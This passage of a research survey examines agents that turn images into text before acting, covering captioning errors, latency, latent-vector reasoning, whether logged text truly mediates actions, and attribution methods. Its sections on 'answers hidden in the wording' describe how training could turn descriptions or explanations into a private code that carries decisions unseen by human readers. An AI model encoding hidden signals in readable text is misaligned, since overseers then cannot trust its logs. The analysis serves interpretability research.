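An agent that decides from text alone can lose information about distance. Zhou and colleagues saw agents stop as soon as the target came into view, apparently because the captions didn't indicate how far away it was. In 216 trials with GPT-3.5, adding lists of nearby objects raised success from about 11% to 16%, but adding distances raised it by only another 0.7 points, which is one or two trials. Success also varied with the width of each captioned view. It was 14% with 30-degree views, 17% with 45-degree views and 10% with 60-degree views. Zhou and colleagues explain that a narrow view often cuts off objects, while a wide one produces a vague description of the room.

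Greater precision can also make the text harder to use. When Lin and colleagues added exact angles to phrases such as "turn left", NavCoT's success on 90 test routes fell from 53% to 18%. They suggest that the angles acted as noise, since human instructions generally don't include them. The sample is small, but a drop from 48 successes to 16 is unlikely to be chance. A newer language model might handle angles better.

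Text descriptions can also fail to distinguish similar objects and rooms. In a LangNav log from Pan and colleagues' paper, three of the five available views at one step are bedrooms with a bed, and their captions differ mainly in whether they mention a dresser or a mirror. LangNav outputs its choice by repeating a caption, so if two captions were identical, its answer would not show which view it had selected.

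Shape and motion matter more when the agent controls its own movements. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is poorly suited to conveying the geometry and dynamics a robot needs. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm puts either a cup or a book into the same compartment. The arm reaches for both in much the same way, but the book is larger and has to go in differently. A description could mention the book and the compartment without giving the size or angle the arm needs. A caption of a single still image also leaves out how fast anything is moving. ALFWorld doesn't test the effect of losing these details, because the simulator carries out the movements.

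### What the extra step costs in time

Aissi and colleagues report that a plain description pipeline took 2.14 seconds per step in ALFWorld on an H100 processor, and that PRISM's questions and answers raised this to 6.35 seconds. Multiplied by the average number of steps, this works out to about 109 seconds per episode for PRISM, more than twice the plain pipeline's 45. They argue that PRISM makes up for the delay by needing fewer steps, but the drop from 20.9 to 17.1 per episode is too small to do so. They give no timing for an image-fed agent, so the time added by the description itself is unknown.

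The choice of language model can affect decision time as much as the number of steps does. NavCoT took about 0.5 seconds per decision, compared with 9.8 seconds for GPT-4.

Delays of this length are tolerable when each decision is a command like "go to the fridge", but robots that control their own movements need decisions much faster. Wu, Matsushima and Ota ran their model ten times a second on a two-armed robot and twice a second on a mobile one. The two-armed robot would complete about 21 of those cycles in the 2.14 seconds a description pipeline takes per step. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ, but it suggests that a text bottleneck is better suited to choosing what to do next than to steering an arm.

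### Reasoning in internal vectors

Some researchers keep a reasoning step before the action but replace the words with vectors (lists of numbers inside the model). In the design by Wu and colleagues, a vision-language-action model (VLA) receives the image and instruction and produces up to two "thought" vectors. It compresses each into a code of 128 numbers, then uses the decoded codes to generate the next 16 actions. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model must also predict the right actions from the same codes. This is meant to prevent codes that only one model can use.

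Wu and colleagues tested the design on LIBERO-PRO, which changes robot-arm tasks in controlled ways. Its average success rate was 64%, compared with 58% for π0.5, the VLA they built it on. Most of the gain came when objects had moved (from 27% to 39%) and when the task itself had changed (from 25% to 37%). The model also did better than π0.5 on two real robots, although the two-armed robot had only ten trials per task.

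The vectors improved π0.5, but Wu and colleagues did not train a version that reasons in text, so these results don't establish that vectors are better than words. They also don't report a speed comparison with written reasoning, though two vectors should take less time to produce than a paragraph. Other groups have proposed similar designs for efficiency.

The vectors are much harder to inspect than a description. Wu and colleagues study them by reducing them to points on a plot. In one test the robot had to pick up green socks, and people threw other objects into view first. The points stayed close together until the socks appeared, then moved to a different region. The plot shows that the model's internal state changed, but someone who had not seen the scene could not tell from the plot that the robot had noticed socks.

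## What does the bottleneck guarantee, and what does it leave open?

An agent that decides from text leaves a log that people can read, unlike the internal vectors that Wu and colleagues studied. The log helps explain an action only if it limits what could have produced that action. A text bottleneck does limit this, but less than many readers would assume.

### Two kitchens with one description

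In a strict text bottleneck, the image *o* reaches the reasoning module only as the description *d*. If *r*(*a* | *d*, *g*, *h*) is the probability that the module gives to an action *a* when the goal is *g* and the history is *h*, then

P(*a* | *o*, *g*, *h*) = *r*(*a* | *d*, *g*, *h*)

The image affects the choice of action only through its description. If two images produce the same description, and the goal and history are also the same, each action has the same probability for both images.

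In VIPER's potato episode, the first description mentions a counter with a tomato, a knife, a paper roll and "other objects". Two different kitchens could get this description, one with a potato among the unnamed objects and one with a sponge instead. An agent told to put a hot potato in the fridge would be equally likely to go to the microwave in both kitchens, because its input is the same.

The guarantee is more useful in reverse, because if the agent behaves differently in two kitchens with the same goal and history, the descriptions must differ, and a person can compare two short texts to find out how. With a VLA, the difference could lie anywhere in the images. However, details that the descriptions don't mention can still affect the action. For example, patterned wallpaper could cause the perception module to miss the potato.

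If the perception module samples its words, the same image can produce different descriptions. The probability of an action given the image is then an average over those descriptions:

P(*a* | *o*, *g*, *h*) = Σ p(*d* | *o*) × *r*(*a* | *d*, *g*, *h*)

The guarantee still holds once a particular description is fixed. VIPER avoids the complication because greedy decoding gives one description per image.

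The history has to match as well, because the descriptions alone can't explain why the agent acts differently at some steps in VIPER's logs. In the egg episode, two consecutive steps have exactly the same description, of a microwave with an egg in front of it. The agent heats the egg at one step and leaves for the countertop at the next. In the potato episode, the same description of a fridge with two tomatoes comes before the agent puts in a tomato and, much later, before it puts in an apple.

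### When text is a mediator

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a similar property in terms of cause and effect. They study driving models that write a scene description, a justification and a planned manoeuvre before producing a path for the car. The text is a mediator if the image affects the action only through it. For an agent with a single description, their condition becomes

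P(*a* | do(*d* = *d*′), *o*, *g*, *h*) = *r*(*a* | *d*′, *g*, *h*)

Here do(*d* = *d*′) means replacing the description with *d*′ while leaving the image unchanged. In their example, the text "lane keeping" becomes "turn right". The car must then turn right, and the model must have no other path through which the image could restore the original action.

Text can agree with an action without having influenced it. A driving model could work out from the image that it should turn right, and separately write "turn right" from the same image. The text and the path would match in every log, but overwriting the text would not change the path. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. Checking for agreement can expose some unfaithful text, but it cannot show that the model used the text that passes to choose its action.

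A strict text bottleneck rules out this failure, because the reasoning module has no image to fall back on. But even a reasoning module that went to the fridge regardless of the text would satisfy the equation, since the image would have no influence after the overwrite. The turning car case adds a second requirement, that the action change in the way the new text implies. No architecture guarantees that, so researchers have to test for it.

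### What the list of actions gives away

VIPER's reasoning module receives no image features, so its bottleneck is strict. But its commands include names such as "tomato 2" and "garbagecan 1", and none of the printed descriptions numbers an object. The numbers come from the list of possible actions that VIPER scores at each step. If that list changes with the scene, it gives the module information about the scene that bypasses the descriptions.

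Aissi and colleagues do not explain where the list comes from, and the evidence from related software is mixed. TextWorld, the text-game engine behind ALFWorld's text version, builds its list from the actions that are valid at that moment. But Shridhar and colleagues note in the instructions for ALFWorld's code that this list is not available in the image version.

Other researchers have nonetheless used such a list with ALFWorld's images. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prints one of the prompts for its agent, RL4VLM. The agent is at an open cabinet containing 11 objects, and the list has a "take" command for each, such as "take pan 1 from cabinet 1". The list also names 33 other places to go, including drawers whose contents the agent has not seen. The goal involves a mug, but the list has no command for taking one,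 so an agent could tell without using the image that the cabinet contains no mug.

VIPER probably used a similar list. Aissi and colleagues treat RL4VLM as the closest earlier system, and the main difference they describe in action selection is that RL4VLM writes its action freely while VIPER can only pick from the possible ones. The potato episode also suggests such a list. The agent takes "tomato 2" from the garbage can and later heats it, although the description mentions only a tomato on a table. With a fixed list covering every object and place, it would have had to guess both the number and the location. Checking VIPER's code could confirm or refute this inference.

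A list that depends on the scene weakens the guarantee. The action probabilities are guaranteed to match only if the two scenes have the same description, goal, history and list. In the two imagined kitchens, "take potato 1 from countertop 1" could be on one list and missing from the other. The agent might then find the potato even though its description never mentioned one.

### How far an agent can get with the list alone

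*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) tested a policy that reads the list of actions in ALFWorld and ignores the observation. It solved every unseen game. The researchers then added decoys, so that the list at every location included actions for taking every object of the kind the agent needed. The policy's success rate fell to 18.7%, while a matching policy that read the observation was unaffected.

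The trained agents in the same paper varied in what they relied on. The researchers edited the observation or the list and scored how strongly each agent responded. A 7-billion-parameter agent responded more to edits of the observation (0.50) than of the list (0.25). A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with the same method responded more to edits of the list (0.44) than of the observation (0.24). A high success rate therefore does not show that an agent is using its observations.

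VIPER's prompt doesn't include the list, but the list still determines which actions the agent can choose. Suppose behavioural cloning taught Mistral-7B to give "take egg" a high probability whenever the goal involves an egg. The agent could then go from place to place until that command became available, and take the egg without using the description. Its log would look sensible, especially where Florence-2 happened to mention the egg. Aissi and colleagues don't report a test with decoys, so we don't know how much VIPER relies on this shortcut.

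Removing the list altogether is a less informative test. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untrained language model succeeded in 11.5% of attempts on the text version of ALFWorld with the list and 0.02% without it. But the model could already read the names and numbers of objects in the simulator's text, so much of the gap probably comes from knowing how to word a valid command. Without the list, 98% of its steps failed to carry out any action, compared with 63% with it. Decoys leave the wording of commands intact, so they better separate this effect from the list's other effects.

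Developers can close this route by having the agent write its commands word by word without using the list, as Shridhar and colleagues' own agent, BUTLER, does. A simpler remedy is to print the list in the log next to the description, so that a reader has everything the agent had. *GTR* (2025) closed a different route by removing ALFWorld's own text description so that its agent would rely on the image.

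### What past actions and the goal add

Past actions can carry information from the list into later steps. In VIPER's candle example, only the past action "take candle 1 from toilet 1" indicates that the agent has picked up the candle. That command came from the list, so the agent may have found the candle without any description mentioning it.

VIPER's prompt lists what the agent did but not whether it worked. Agents that do receive feedback may still ignore it. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* replaced the feedback after successful actions with the message "Nothing happens." All but one of the agents nearly always chose the same next action as they had with the original feedback. They seem to have assumed that an action had succeeded because they had tried it. A person explaining such an agent's next step needs its past actions at least as much as its latest observation.

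The goal contains no information about the current view, so it doesn't let visual information bypass the description. But it can determine much of the agent's behaviour by itself, since heating a potato will involve finding it, picking it up and using a microwave in any kitchen. *SCOPER* (2026) tested this by giving agents black images in simulated homes. They still covered 4.7% to 41.5% of the action structure the tasks required, depending on the model. Completing a task was much harder, because the agent had to identify particular objects and check whether its actions had worked. An agent that goes to the microwave may therefore be following the usual steps for heating a potato, whatever the description contains.

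### Text that loses its ordinary meaning

Even if the description is the only route from image to action, its words may affect the reasoning module's output in ways that don't match their ordinary meaning. The clearest example comes from image classification. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) jointly trained a captioning model that writes an explanation of the image and a classifier that uses the explanation to predict a label, such as a bird species. In the main version, the classifier also receives image features.

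The training loss has two parts:

L = L_classification + λ × R, where R = −log p(*e*₀ | image)

Here *e*₀ is the caption that a frozen copy of the original captioning model writes for the same image. The penalty *R* grows when the trained model gives that caption a low probability, so it keeps the explanations close to ordinary captions. The weight λ, usually 0.1, sets how much the penalty counts compared with getting the label right.

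Without the penalty, the explanations collapsed. The model described a photograph of a lynx by repeating the word "when", and a photograph of a flycatcher with a string of 2s. Accuracy mostly held up:

| Dataset | Image only | Explanation and image, no penalty | Explanation and image, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general objects) | 65% | 67% | 68% |
| Cars | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| Aircraft | 78% | 71% | 74% |
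| Birds | 83% | 62% | 81% |

On ImageNet, accuracy alone would hardly reveal that the explanations had become meaningless, but on birds it fell by 19 points. The classifier could have learned to read the strings as a private code. A simpler explanation is that it relied on the image, since the image-only model was nearly as accurate on ImageNet. Yamaguchi and Nishida do not report a text-only classifier trained without the penalty, which could have distinguished between these two possibilities.

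On cars, the text stayed meaningful only when the penalty applied to the text itself, and a light penalty was enough to make it readable again. Setting λ to 0.01 raised accuracy from 86.6% to 89.2% and made the explanations much more fluent. Keeping the model's weights close to their original values gave 87.5% accuracy, but the explanations matched their images less closely than the original captions did.

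### Whether the classifier used the text

Yamaguchi and Nishida also trained classifiers that received only the explanation. With BLIP, a small captioning model, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68% to 18%. With LLaVA-v1.5, a much larger VLM, it fell from 73% to 71%.

| Dataset | BLIP, text only | BLIP, text and image | LLaVA, text only | LLaVA, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 18% | 68% | 71% | 73% |
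| Birds | 20% | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| Cars | 28% | 89% | 86% | 93% |
| Aircraft | 24% | 74% | 64% | 79% |

They conclude that a stronger VLM closes the gap. That is roughly true for ImageNet and birds, but the text-only classifier still trails by 15 points on aircraft, where classes may differ in details that captions rarely include. BLIP's explanations were fluent, but the text-only classifier performed poorly with them, which shows that a readable explanation may contribute little when the image is also available.

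In another test, Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the explanations of bird photographs with random tokens, using the BLIP version that also receives the image. Accuracy fell from 81% to 44%. The drop shows that the text affects the prediction, and they take it as evidence that the explanations are reliable. But random tokens contain no information about the bird, and 44% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The remaining accuracy must come from the image, which therefore also affects the prediction without going through the text.

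The drop is also hard to interpret. The classifier had never been trained on random tokens, so they may have disrupted its use of the image as well as removing the explanation. A better test would replace the explanation with a fluent description of another species and check whether the predicted label changed to that species. Yamaguchi and Nishida do not report such a test, but they did substitute accurate descriptions written by people, which raised accuracy by about one point.

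### Answers hidden in the wording

Fluent explanations can also carry a hidden signal. A related problem affects concept bottleneck models, which score an image on named concepts and predict the label from those scores. Suppose two species of flycatcher both have olive sides, but the model learns to score one at 0.77 and the other at 0.74. The classifier can then tell the species apart by a difference unrelated to olive sides. Researchers call this concept leakage. A person who reads both scores as "has olive sides" misses the information that decided the label.

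Concept names can also be plainly wrong for the image. In an example from Yamaguchi and Nishida, a concept bottleneck model gave a photograph of an ATR-42 airliner high scores for "canard foreplanes" and "a single-engine propeller". The ATR-42 has two engines and no canards. The model may have made mistakes, or the scores may track something other than what their names describe.

A description can leak information through its wording while staying accurate and natural. For example, it can say "next to" or "beside", or mention the spoon before or after the fork. Ten such two-way choices can distinguish 1,024 cases, more than the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. If training rewarded a perception module only for the success of a reasoning module that reads its text, these choices could come to carry information that people would overlook. A penalty like Yamaguchi and Nishida's would discourage gibberish,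 but it might not remove a signal this subtle.

A private code would also be a problem for consistency checks. Foutter and colleagues argue that text which mediates an action will always pass such checks, but this assumes that each step follows from the one before it in the ordinary meaning of the words. Text in a private code could control the action completely and still look inconsistent to a person.

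Because Florence-2 is frozen, training cannot turn VIPER's descriptions into a code, but Mistral-7B could still learn to use incidental patterns in their wording. Some descriptions begin "This is an animated image" and others "The image shows". If one opening were more common when the agent faced a fridge, Mistral-7B could use it as a clue, though nobody has reported that it does.

### Explaining first and answering second

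Before applying this design to agents, researchers tried a similar one on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In an explain-then-predict system, one model reads both sentences and writes an explanation, and a second model predicts the label from the explanation alone. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, contrasts this with the more common order, in which a system predicts the label and then explains it. Ambsdorf considers explain-then-predict more faithful by design because the label can depend only on the explanation.

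Kumar and Talukdar (2020) object in *NILE* that the first model must work out the label before it can explain it. Explanations for different labels also tend to follow different templates. An explanation of why two sentences contradict each other might read "a dog is not a cat", while an explanation of why one follows from the other might read "a dog is an animal". The second model can then recover the label from the explanation's form and ignore its content. In that case the first model has already made the decision, and the explanation passes on the label without showing how the model chose it.

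Kumar and Talukdar tested this with a system that writes one explanation for each of the three possible labels and then scores all three. The scoring model also receives the original sentences. When they deleted the explanations, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 33.8%, about the level of guessing. When they instead replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair of sentences, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. The system needed an explanation of the right form but made little use of what it was about.

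Kumar and Talukdar largely fixed this through training. A second version learned to score the correct explanation above random ones of the same form. Its normal accuracy was almost unchanged at 91.3%, but accuracy fell to 35.3% when they swapped the explanations. They acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain. The equivalent test for a household agent would be to swap in a description of a different kitchen, because deleting the description could make the agent look more dependent on what it says than it is.

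The design also lowers accuracy. In Kumar and Talukdar's experiments, explain-then-predict reached 86.2%, compared with 91.5% for a model with full access to the sentences. Ambsdorf reports that other researchers found a significant drop on a dataset with more possible answers.

The objection is weaker against VIPER because Florence-2 never receives the goal, so it cannot work out the right action and encode it in the description. Designs that give the goal to the perception module lose this protection. A VLM told to look for an egg might describe only the egg, leaving the reasoning module with little to decide. The log would then show a short description followed by an obvious action, although the real choice would have taken place inside the VLM.

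### The reasoning module is still a neural network

A text bottleneck makes the input to the decision readable, but a language model with billions of parameters still makes the decision. When VIPER takes an egg after reading a description that mentions eggs, the bottleneck doesn't let us tell whether the mention affected the choice. The model might have chosen the egg from the goal and the list alone.

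Che and colleagues trained two copies of a language model to predict what would happen after each action in ALFWorld. One copy learned from the true outcomes, and the other from outcomes that belonged to different steps. The first copy's predictions were correct 57% of the time, and the second's 27%. Yet the two copies succeeded at similar rates (37% and 35%) and chose similar actions when given the same 710 situations. It would be hard to tell from a log of observations and actions that one copy was much worse at predicting what its actions would do.

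Written reasoning of the kind NavGPT produces can also be a poor guide to what the agent does. In one of Che and colleagues' logs, an agent holding an apple stands at an open microwave. It reasons that the microwave won't work because there is no apple inside, and considers the stove instead. It then heats the apple in the microwave anyway, "just in case", and completes the task, although most of its reasoning was against using the microwave.

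## Does the description report what is there and what matters?

A reasoning module can use its description exactly as a reader would expect and still choose badly because the description is wrong or incomplete. The perception module may mention something that is not there, which is usually called object hallucination and is here called invention. It may also leave out something the task needs, as Florence-2 did with the potato in VIPER's failed episode.

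### Measuring invention and omission

Researchers usually use CHAIR or POPE to measure how often a model reports objects that aren't there. CHAIR is the share of objects mentioned in a text that are absent from the scene. POPE tests whether a model answers yes to questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?" when there isn't one. CHAIR ignores omission, so the one-word caption "table" would get a perfect score in any room with a table. Measuring omission requires a third metric, coverage, the share of visible objects that the caption mentions.

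*PatchGate* (Ko, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports how often LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM, invents objects and how many it leaves out. Of the objects the model mentioned, 7.5% were absent, and it mentioned only 49% of the visible objects that annotators had listed. Most existing fixes aim to reduce invented objects, and some make the model leave out more real ones. One fix lowered the share of invented objects to 4.1%, but coverage of the listed objects also fell, to 45%. The paper's own method raised coverage to 56% and lowered the share of invented objects to 6.6%.

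Omission is also harder to notice than invention when only the text is logged. An invented CD gives the reader something to check, because the agent's attempt to pick it up will fail, or a later description of the same table may not mention it. Nothing in the text points to an omitted CD, so the reader would have to know already that it was there.

A description that gets some things right can also look more complete than it is. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) planted one misleading cue in the question of a shape task and another in the image. The VLM gave the wrong answer that the cues pointed to in 49 cases, and in 35 of these its explanation mentioned only the cue in the question. A reader of those explanations would find one cause for the error and might look no further. The reader also could not tell from them whether the model had missed the visual cue or had seen it and left it out.

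Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, asked follow-up questions to tell whether a model had failed to recognise an object or had recognised it but not mentioned it. If a description left out a flashlight, they might ask whether the person by the wall was holding anything, and then what it was. A model that answered correctly had recognised the object. Ko and colleagues found signs that LLaVA-1.5 also left out objects it had recognised. Its internal representation of an image often indicated visible objects that were missing from the caption.

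One likely cause is that VLMs learn from captions written by people, who leave out what seems obvious or unimportant. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that people rarely give counts, positions or absences unless asked. An agent looking for a second egg needs those details.

### How PRISM asks for what is missing

Telling the VLM the goal can lead it to report the object the agent is looking for, whether or not it is there. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tries to elicit such false reports by giving VLMs tasks that involve plausible but absent objects, such as picking up a frying pan from a particular burner.

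PRISM withholds the goal from the VLM and lets the language model ask questions instead. With *p* for the VLM, *r* for the language model, *o* for the image, *g* for the goal and *h* for the recent history, each step runs as follows:

1. The VLM describes the image without the goal: *d*₁ = *p*(*o*).
2. The language model compares this description with the goal and writes questions about what is missing: *Q* = *r*(*d*₁, *g*). Each question has to begin "Do you see". If nothing is missing, the model can reply that it has all the information.
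3. The VLM answers each question from the image: λⱼ = *p*(*q*ⱼ, *o*).
4. The language model merges the first description, the questions and the answers Λ into a final description: *d*₂ = *r*(*d*₁, *Q*, Λ).
5. The language model chooses an action from *d*₂, *g* and *h*. Only at this step does it use the extra weights that it learned in training.

The language model generates two or three questions per step on average. In one example from Aissi and colleagues, the goal is to put a CD on the dining table. The VLM first describes a table with cups, a laptop, a candle and "other things", and some frames in the background. The language model then generates three questions: whether there are any CDs nearby, whether there is a dining table separate from the one with the laptop, and whether there is a way to move CDs to it. The VLM answers no to all three, and the final description lists one table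 with a laptop, no CDs anywhere in the room, no separate dining table and no accessible path to it. When the VLM received the goal directly, it reported a CD on the table.

The questions kept an invented detail out of the description in this case and corrected an omission in another, where the goal was to put a pen in a drawer. The first description mentioned a clock, CDs, books and "other items", but no pen. When asked about a pen, the VLM reported a black one on the table, and the final description included it.

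### How much the questions help

Aissi and colleagues compared several versions of the agent in ALFWorld, using Idefics2 as the VLM and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose actions. The human-written questions in the table come from an earlier dataset for household agents.

| What the action is based on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain description | 69% |
| Description by a VLM that knows the goal | 64% |
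| Questions and answers only | 70% |
| Plain description with questions and answers appended | 72% |
| PRISM's merged description | 75% |
| Merged description, human-written questions | 77% |
| Merged description, human-written questions, simulator's answers | 77% |

PRISM's lead over the plain description is about eight episodes out of 134, which could easily be due to chance. The gain was similar with Mistral-7B as the language model, but that comparison used the same tasks and VLM, so it adds only limited support. The 11-point lead over the VLM that knew the goal is at the edge of what chance could explain.

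Human-written questions did slightly better, by one heating task and one cooling task, because the people who wrote them knew the simulator. For a task that involved heating an egg, they asked about a microwave, while the language model asked about "a stove or heating source".

The last two rows of the table have identical scores on all six task types, which Aissi and colleagues take as evidence that the VLM's answers are good enough. In a separate check of 1,000 steps, they measured a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93 against the simulator's records. If a "yes" counts as a positive answer, about one in eleven of the VLM's "yes" answers was wrong, and it missed about 7% of the objects present. Some of the missed objects may have been hidden from view, since the simulator lists hidden objects too.

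It is still surprising that correcting these errors did not raise the score for any type of task. The agent may recover from an occasional wrong answer at a later step, as Aissi and colleagues suggest. It may also make little use of some of the answers. We can't tell which explanation is right from success rates, but we could test them by changing an answer and rerunning the step.

### Are the descriptions themselves better?

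Aissi and colleagues also compared the descriptions with the simulator's own text. PRISM's descriptions scored higher than plain ones on three automatic similarity measures. GPT-5, used as a judge, chose PRISM's description in 46.6% of cases and the plain one in 25.9%.

These results are good evidence that PRISM's descriptions include more of the relevant objects, but weaker evidence that they include fewer invented ones. The judge's instructions were to focus on whether each description included all the objects in the simulator's text, and did not mention penalising extra ones. The printed prompt also lists PRISM's description last, and the paper does not report shuffling the order.

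Automatic similarity scores can also be unreliable. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, asked trained annotators to accept or correct video captions written by six recent models. BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, separated accepted captions from ones that needed correction no better than chance. PRISM's evaluation used three other scores, two of which also rely on overlapping words.

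PRISM's tendency to report absences is a further complication. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) points out that a phrase such as "no people are visible" mentions people without asserting that there are any. A test that finds invented objects by matching words could count PRISM's "no CDs" as an invented CD. A test for overlap could wrongly give credit for the word "CD" when the simulator lists a CD that the VLM failed to see.

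### The result in navigation

The clearest evidence for PRISM's method comes from Room-to-Room, where the larger test makes a chance result less likely. Aissi and colleagues rebuilt DiscussNav, an earlier agent that adds answers from a VLM to its scene description, using PRISM's models and questions. PRISM reached 46.1%, and the rebuilt DiscussNav reached 35.5%. Since the questions were the same, the gap suggests that merging the answers into one description helped. In one example, merging shortened the prompt from 1,764 tokens to 967.

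PRISM's lead is less impressive when compared with earlier published results. Aissi and colleagues compare PRISM with the version of LangNav trained on only 100 real routes, but PRISM leads the fully trained version by just three points and remains far behind the best image-fed agents. PRISM came within three metres of the goal in 65% of runs but stopped there in only 46%, so it often failed to recognise that it had arrived.

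### What happens to the record

PRISM's final descriptions depend more on the goal than VIPER's do. The merging prompt does not include the goal, but the questions reflect it, and the same language model writes the final description and then chooses the action. The final description is therefore not an independent record of the scene.

The merging step can also introduce errors. In the CD example, the final description includes a chair, a lamp and a clock, none of which appear in the first description or the printed answers. It leaves out the cups, the candle and the frames. It also changes the VLM's report of no CDs "nearby in this scene" to no CDs "anywhere in the room". A CD could have been in a drawer, so an agent that took the final description literally might stop searching too soon.

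Such problems are hard to spot because the merging instructions tell the language model to remove contradictions and not to mention uncertainty. In two examples from the paper, the goal is to walk down a flight of stairs, and the first description of the view ahead is almost word for word the same. When asked whether there is a staircase leading down, the VLM answers no in one example and yes in the other. The final description then reports no staircase in the first case and a staircase with landings and handrails in the second. Both are written as plain fact, and a reader without the image could not tell which to believe.

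However, PRISM's questions can help explain some omissions. If a plain description doesn't mention a potato, the reader can't tell why. In PRISM's full record, the reader could see whether the language model had asked about a potato and what the VLM had answered. If the VLM had wrongly answered "no", that would point to a perception error, whereas a missing question would point to the language model. The questions can't correct an omission if the language model never asks about what is missing.

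Developers can keep most of these benefits by logging the first description, the questions and the answers alongside the final text. The goal still doesn't influence the first description, and the answers show what the VLM reported before the language model rewrote it. The agent can still act on the shorter merged text. Training also doesn't change the weights used to write the questions and the merged description, so it can't turn their wording into a private code.

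### Do newer models invent and omit less?

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much useful information captions preserve. It compares a VLM's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when it can see the image with the accuracy of a text-only model that has only the VLM's caption. The embodied part has 200 images, including first-person video frames, indoor scans and robot recordings, with about 46 questions per image. The table gives the drop in accuracy from image to caption, in percentage points.

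| VLM | Loss on embodied scenes | Loss on product images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 41.8 | 25.0 |

GPT-5 helped write and check the questions, which may have favoured it. But its loss on embodied scenes is still much larger than the small losses that *Perception or Reasoning?* found for general questions about images. Dozens of questions about one image probably cover details that descriptions usually leave out.

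The descriptions lost information mostly by omitting it rather than misstating it. On questions about perception in embodied scenes, the text-only model chose the option "Cannot answer from the caption" 37% of the time, averaged over all the VLMs tested. Subtracting the partial credit that Yang and colleagues give for this choice shows that the model answered roughly 54% of the questions correctly and 9% incorrectly.

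Increasing the average caption length from 317 to 471 words raised accuracy by less than half a point. Giving the VLMs a list of topics to cover lowered scores in 23 of 25 categories compared with just asking for a long caption, partly because the models filled in the list like a form. The effect was weaker for strong models on embodied scenes, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the list. These results support PRISM's approach of asking about particular objects, although Yang and colleagues did not test follow-up questions.

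By contrast, factual errors were more common than important omissions in the 2026 models that Khedia and colleagues tested. Annotators recorded a factual error in 34% of captions and an important omission in 18%. In one household clip, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a person cleaning a tiled wall as two people twisting a piece of fabric together. The most factually accurate model, Qwen3.8-Max, still made a factual error in 25% of its captions. Only 35 of the 196 clips were first-person household videos, and the paper does not report separate results for them.

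The difference comes partly from what counts as an omission. Khedia and colleagues' annotators marked only missing information that was central to the clip and ignored background details. In a household task, a background detail can become central when someone asks for it, so a caption of a kitchen table that left out a small potato might pass this test and still cause an agent to fail.

Other tests suggest that newer models make fewer gross errors. Murlidaran and Eckstein compared models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images and found that the newest, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing important objects. But they asked for one-sentence descriptions and told the models to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene. In *No Place to Hide* (2026), a video hallucination test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came much closer to human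 performance than earlier models. *AVSCap* (2026) found that when models described video with sound, the weaker ones' errors were mostly omitted events, while the stronger ones' errors were mostly wrong fine details.

Expectations can still lead VLMs to report things that aren't there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edited photographs to remove an essential part of an object and found that VLMs often reported the part as visible. A household agent might make the same mistake with a tap that has lost its handle.

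Stronger models therefore describe fewer objects that aren't there, but they have less clearly solved the problem of omitting details a task may need. PRISM's main results use Idefics2, a VLM from 2024, so they don't show how much a newer VLM would still gain from questions.

Even a perfect description would not stop the language model from inventing objects. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an accurate list of the objects in a simulated home and asked them to turn a task into goals for a robot. When the task mentioned one irrelevant object that was not on the list, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters included it in the goals in 51% to 81% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 3%. When everything the task required was missing, model size helped less, and GPT-4o included 61% of the absent objects it was tested on.

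Some of the stronger models avoided naming absent objects but still chose badly. One model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a home that had none, and it set the goal of turning on the shower.

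## How are the words and image regions behind a decision found, and can the result be trusted?

A description of a kitchen counter may correctly list ten objects without showing which of them led to the action. Attribution methods try to show this by scoring how much each word or pixel contributed to an output. VIPER uses one such method, integrated gradients, twice, first to find the words behind an action and then to find the part of the image behind each word. The published examples look convincing, but Aissi and colleagues did not measure how often these attributions are correct, and the method has a mixed record on similar models.

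### How integrated gradients works

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method compares the real input with a neutral one, such as a black image or a row of meaningless tokens, and divides the resulting difference in output among the parts of the input. If *F* is the output, *x* the real input and *x*′ the neutral one, part *i* gets the score

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

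The gradient ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with *x*ᵢ. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from neutral to real, and the integral averages the gradient along that line.

The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. If replacing a neutral description with the real one raises the probability of taking an egg from 0.1 to 0.9, the word scores add up to 0.8. Researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps and can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change.

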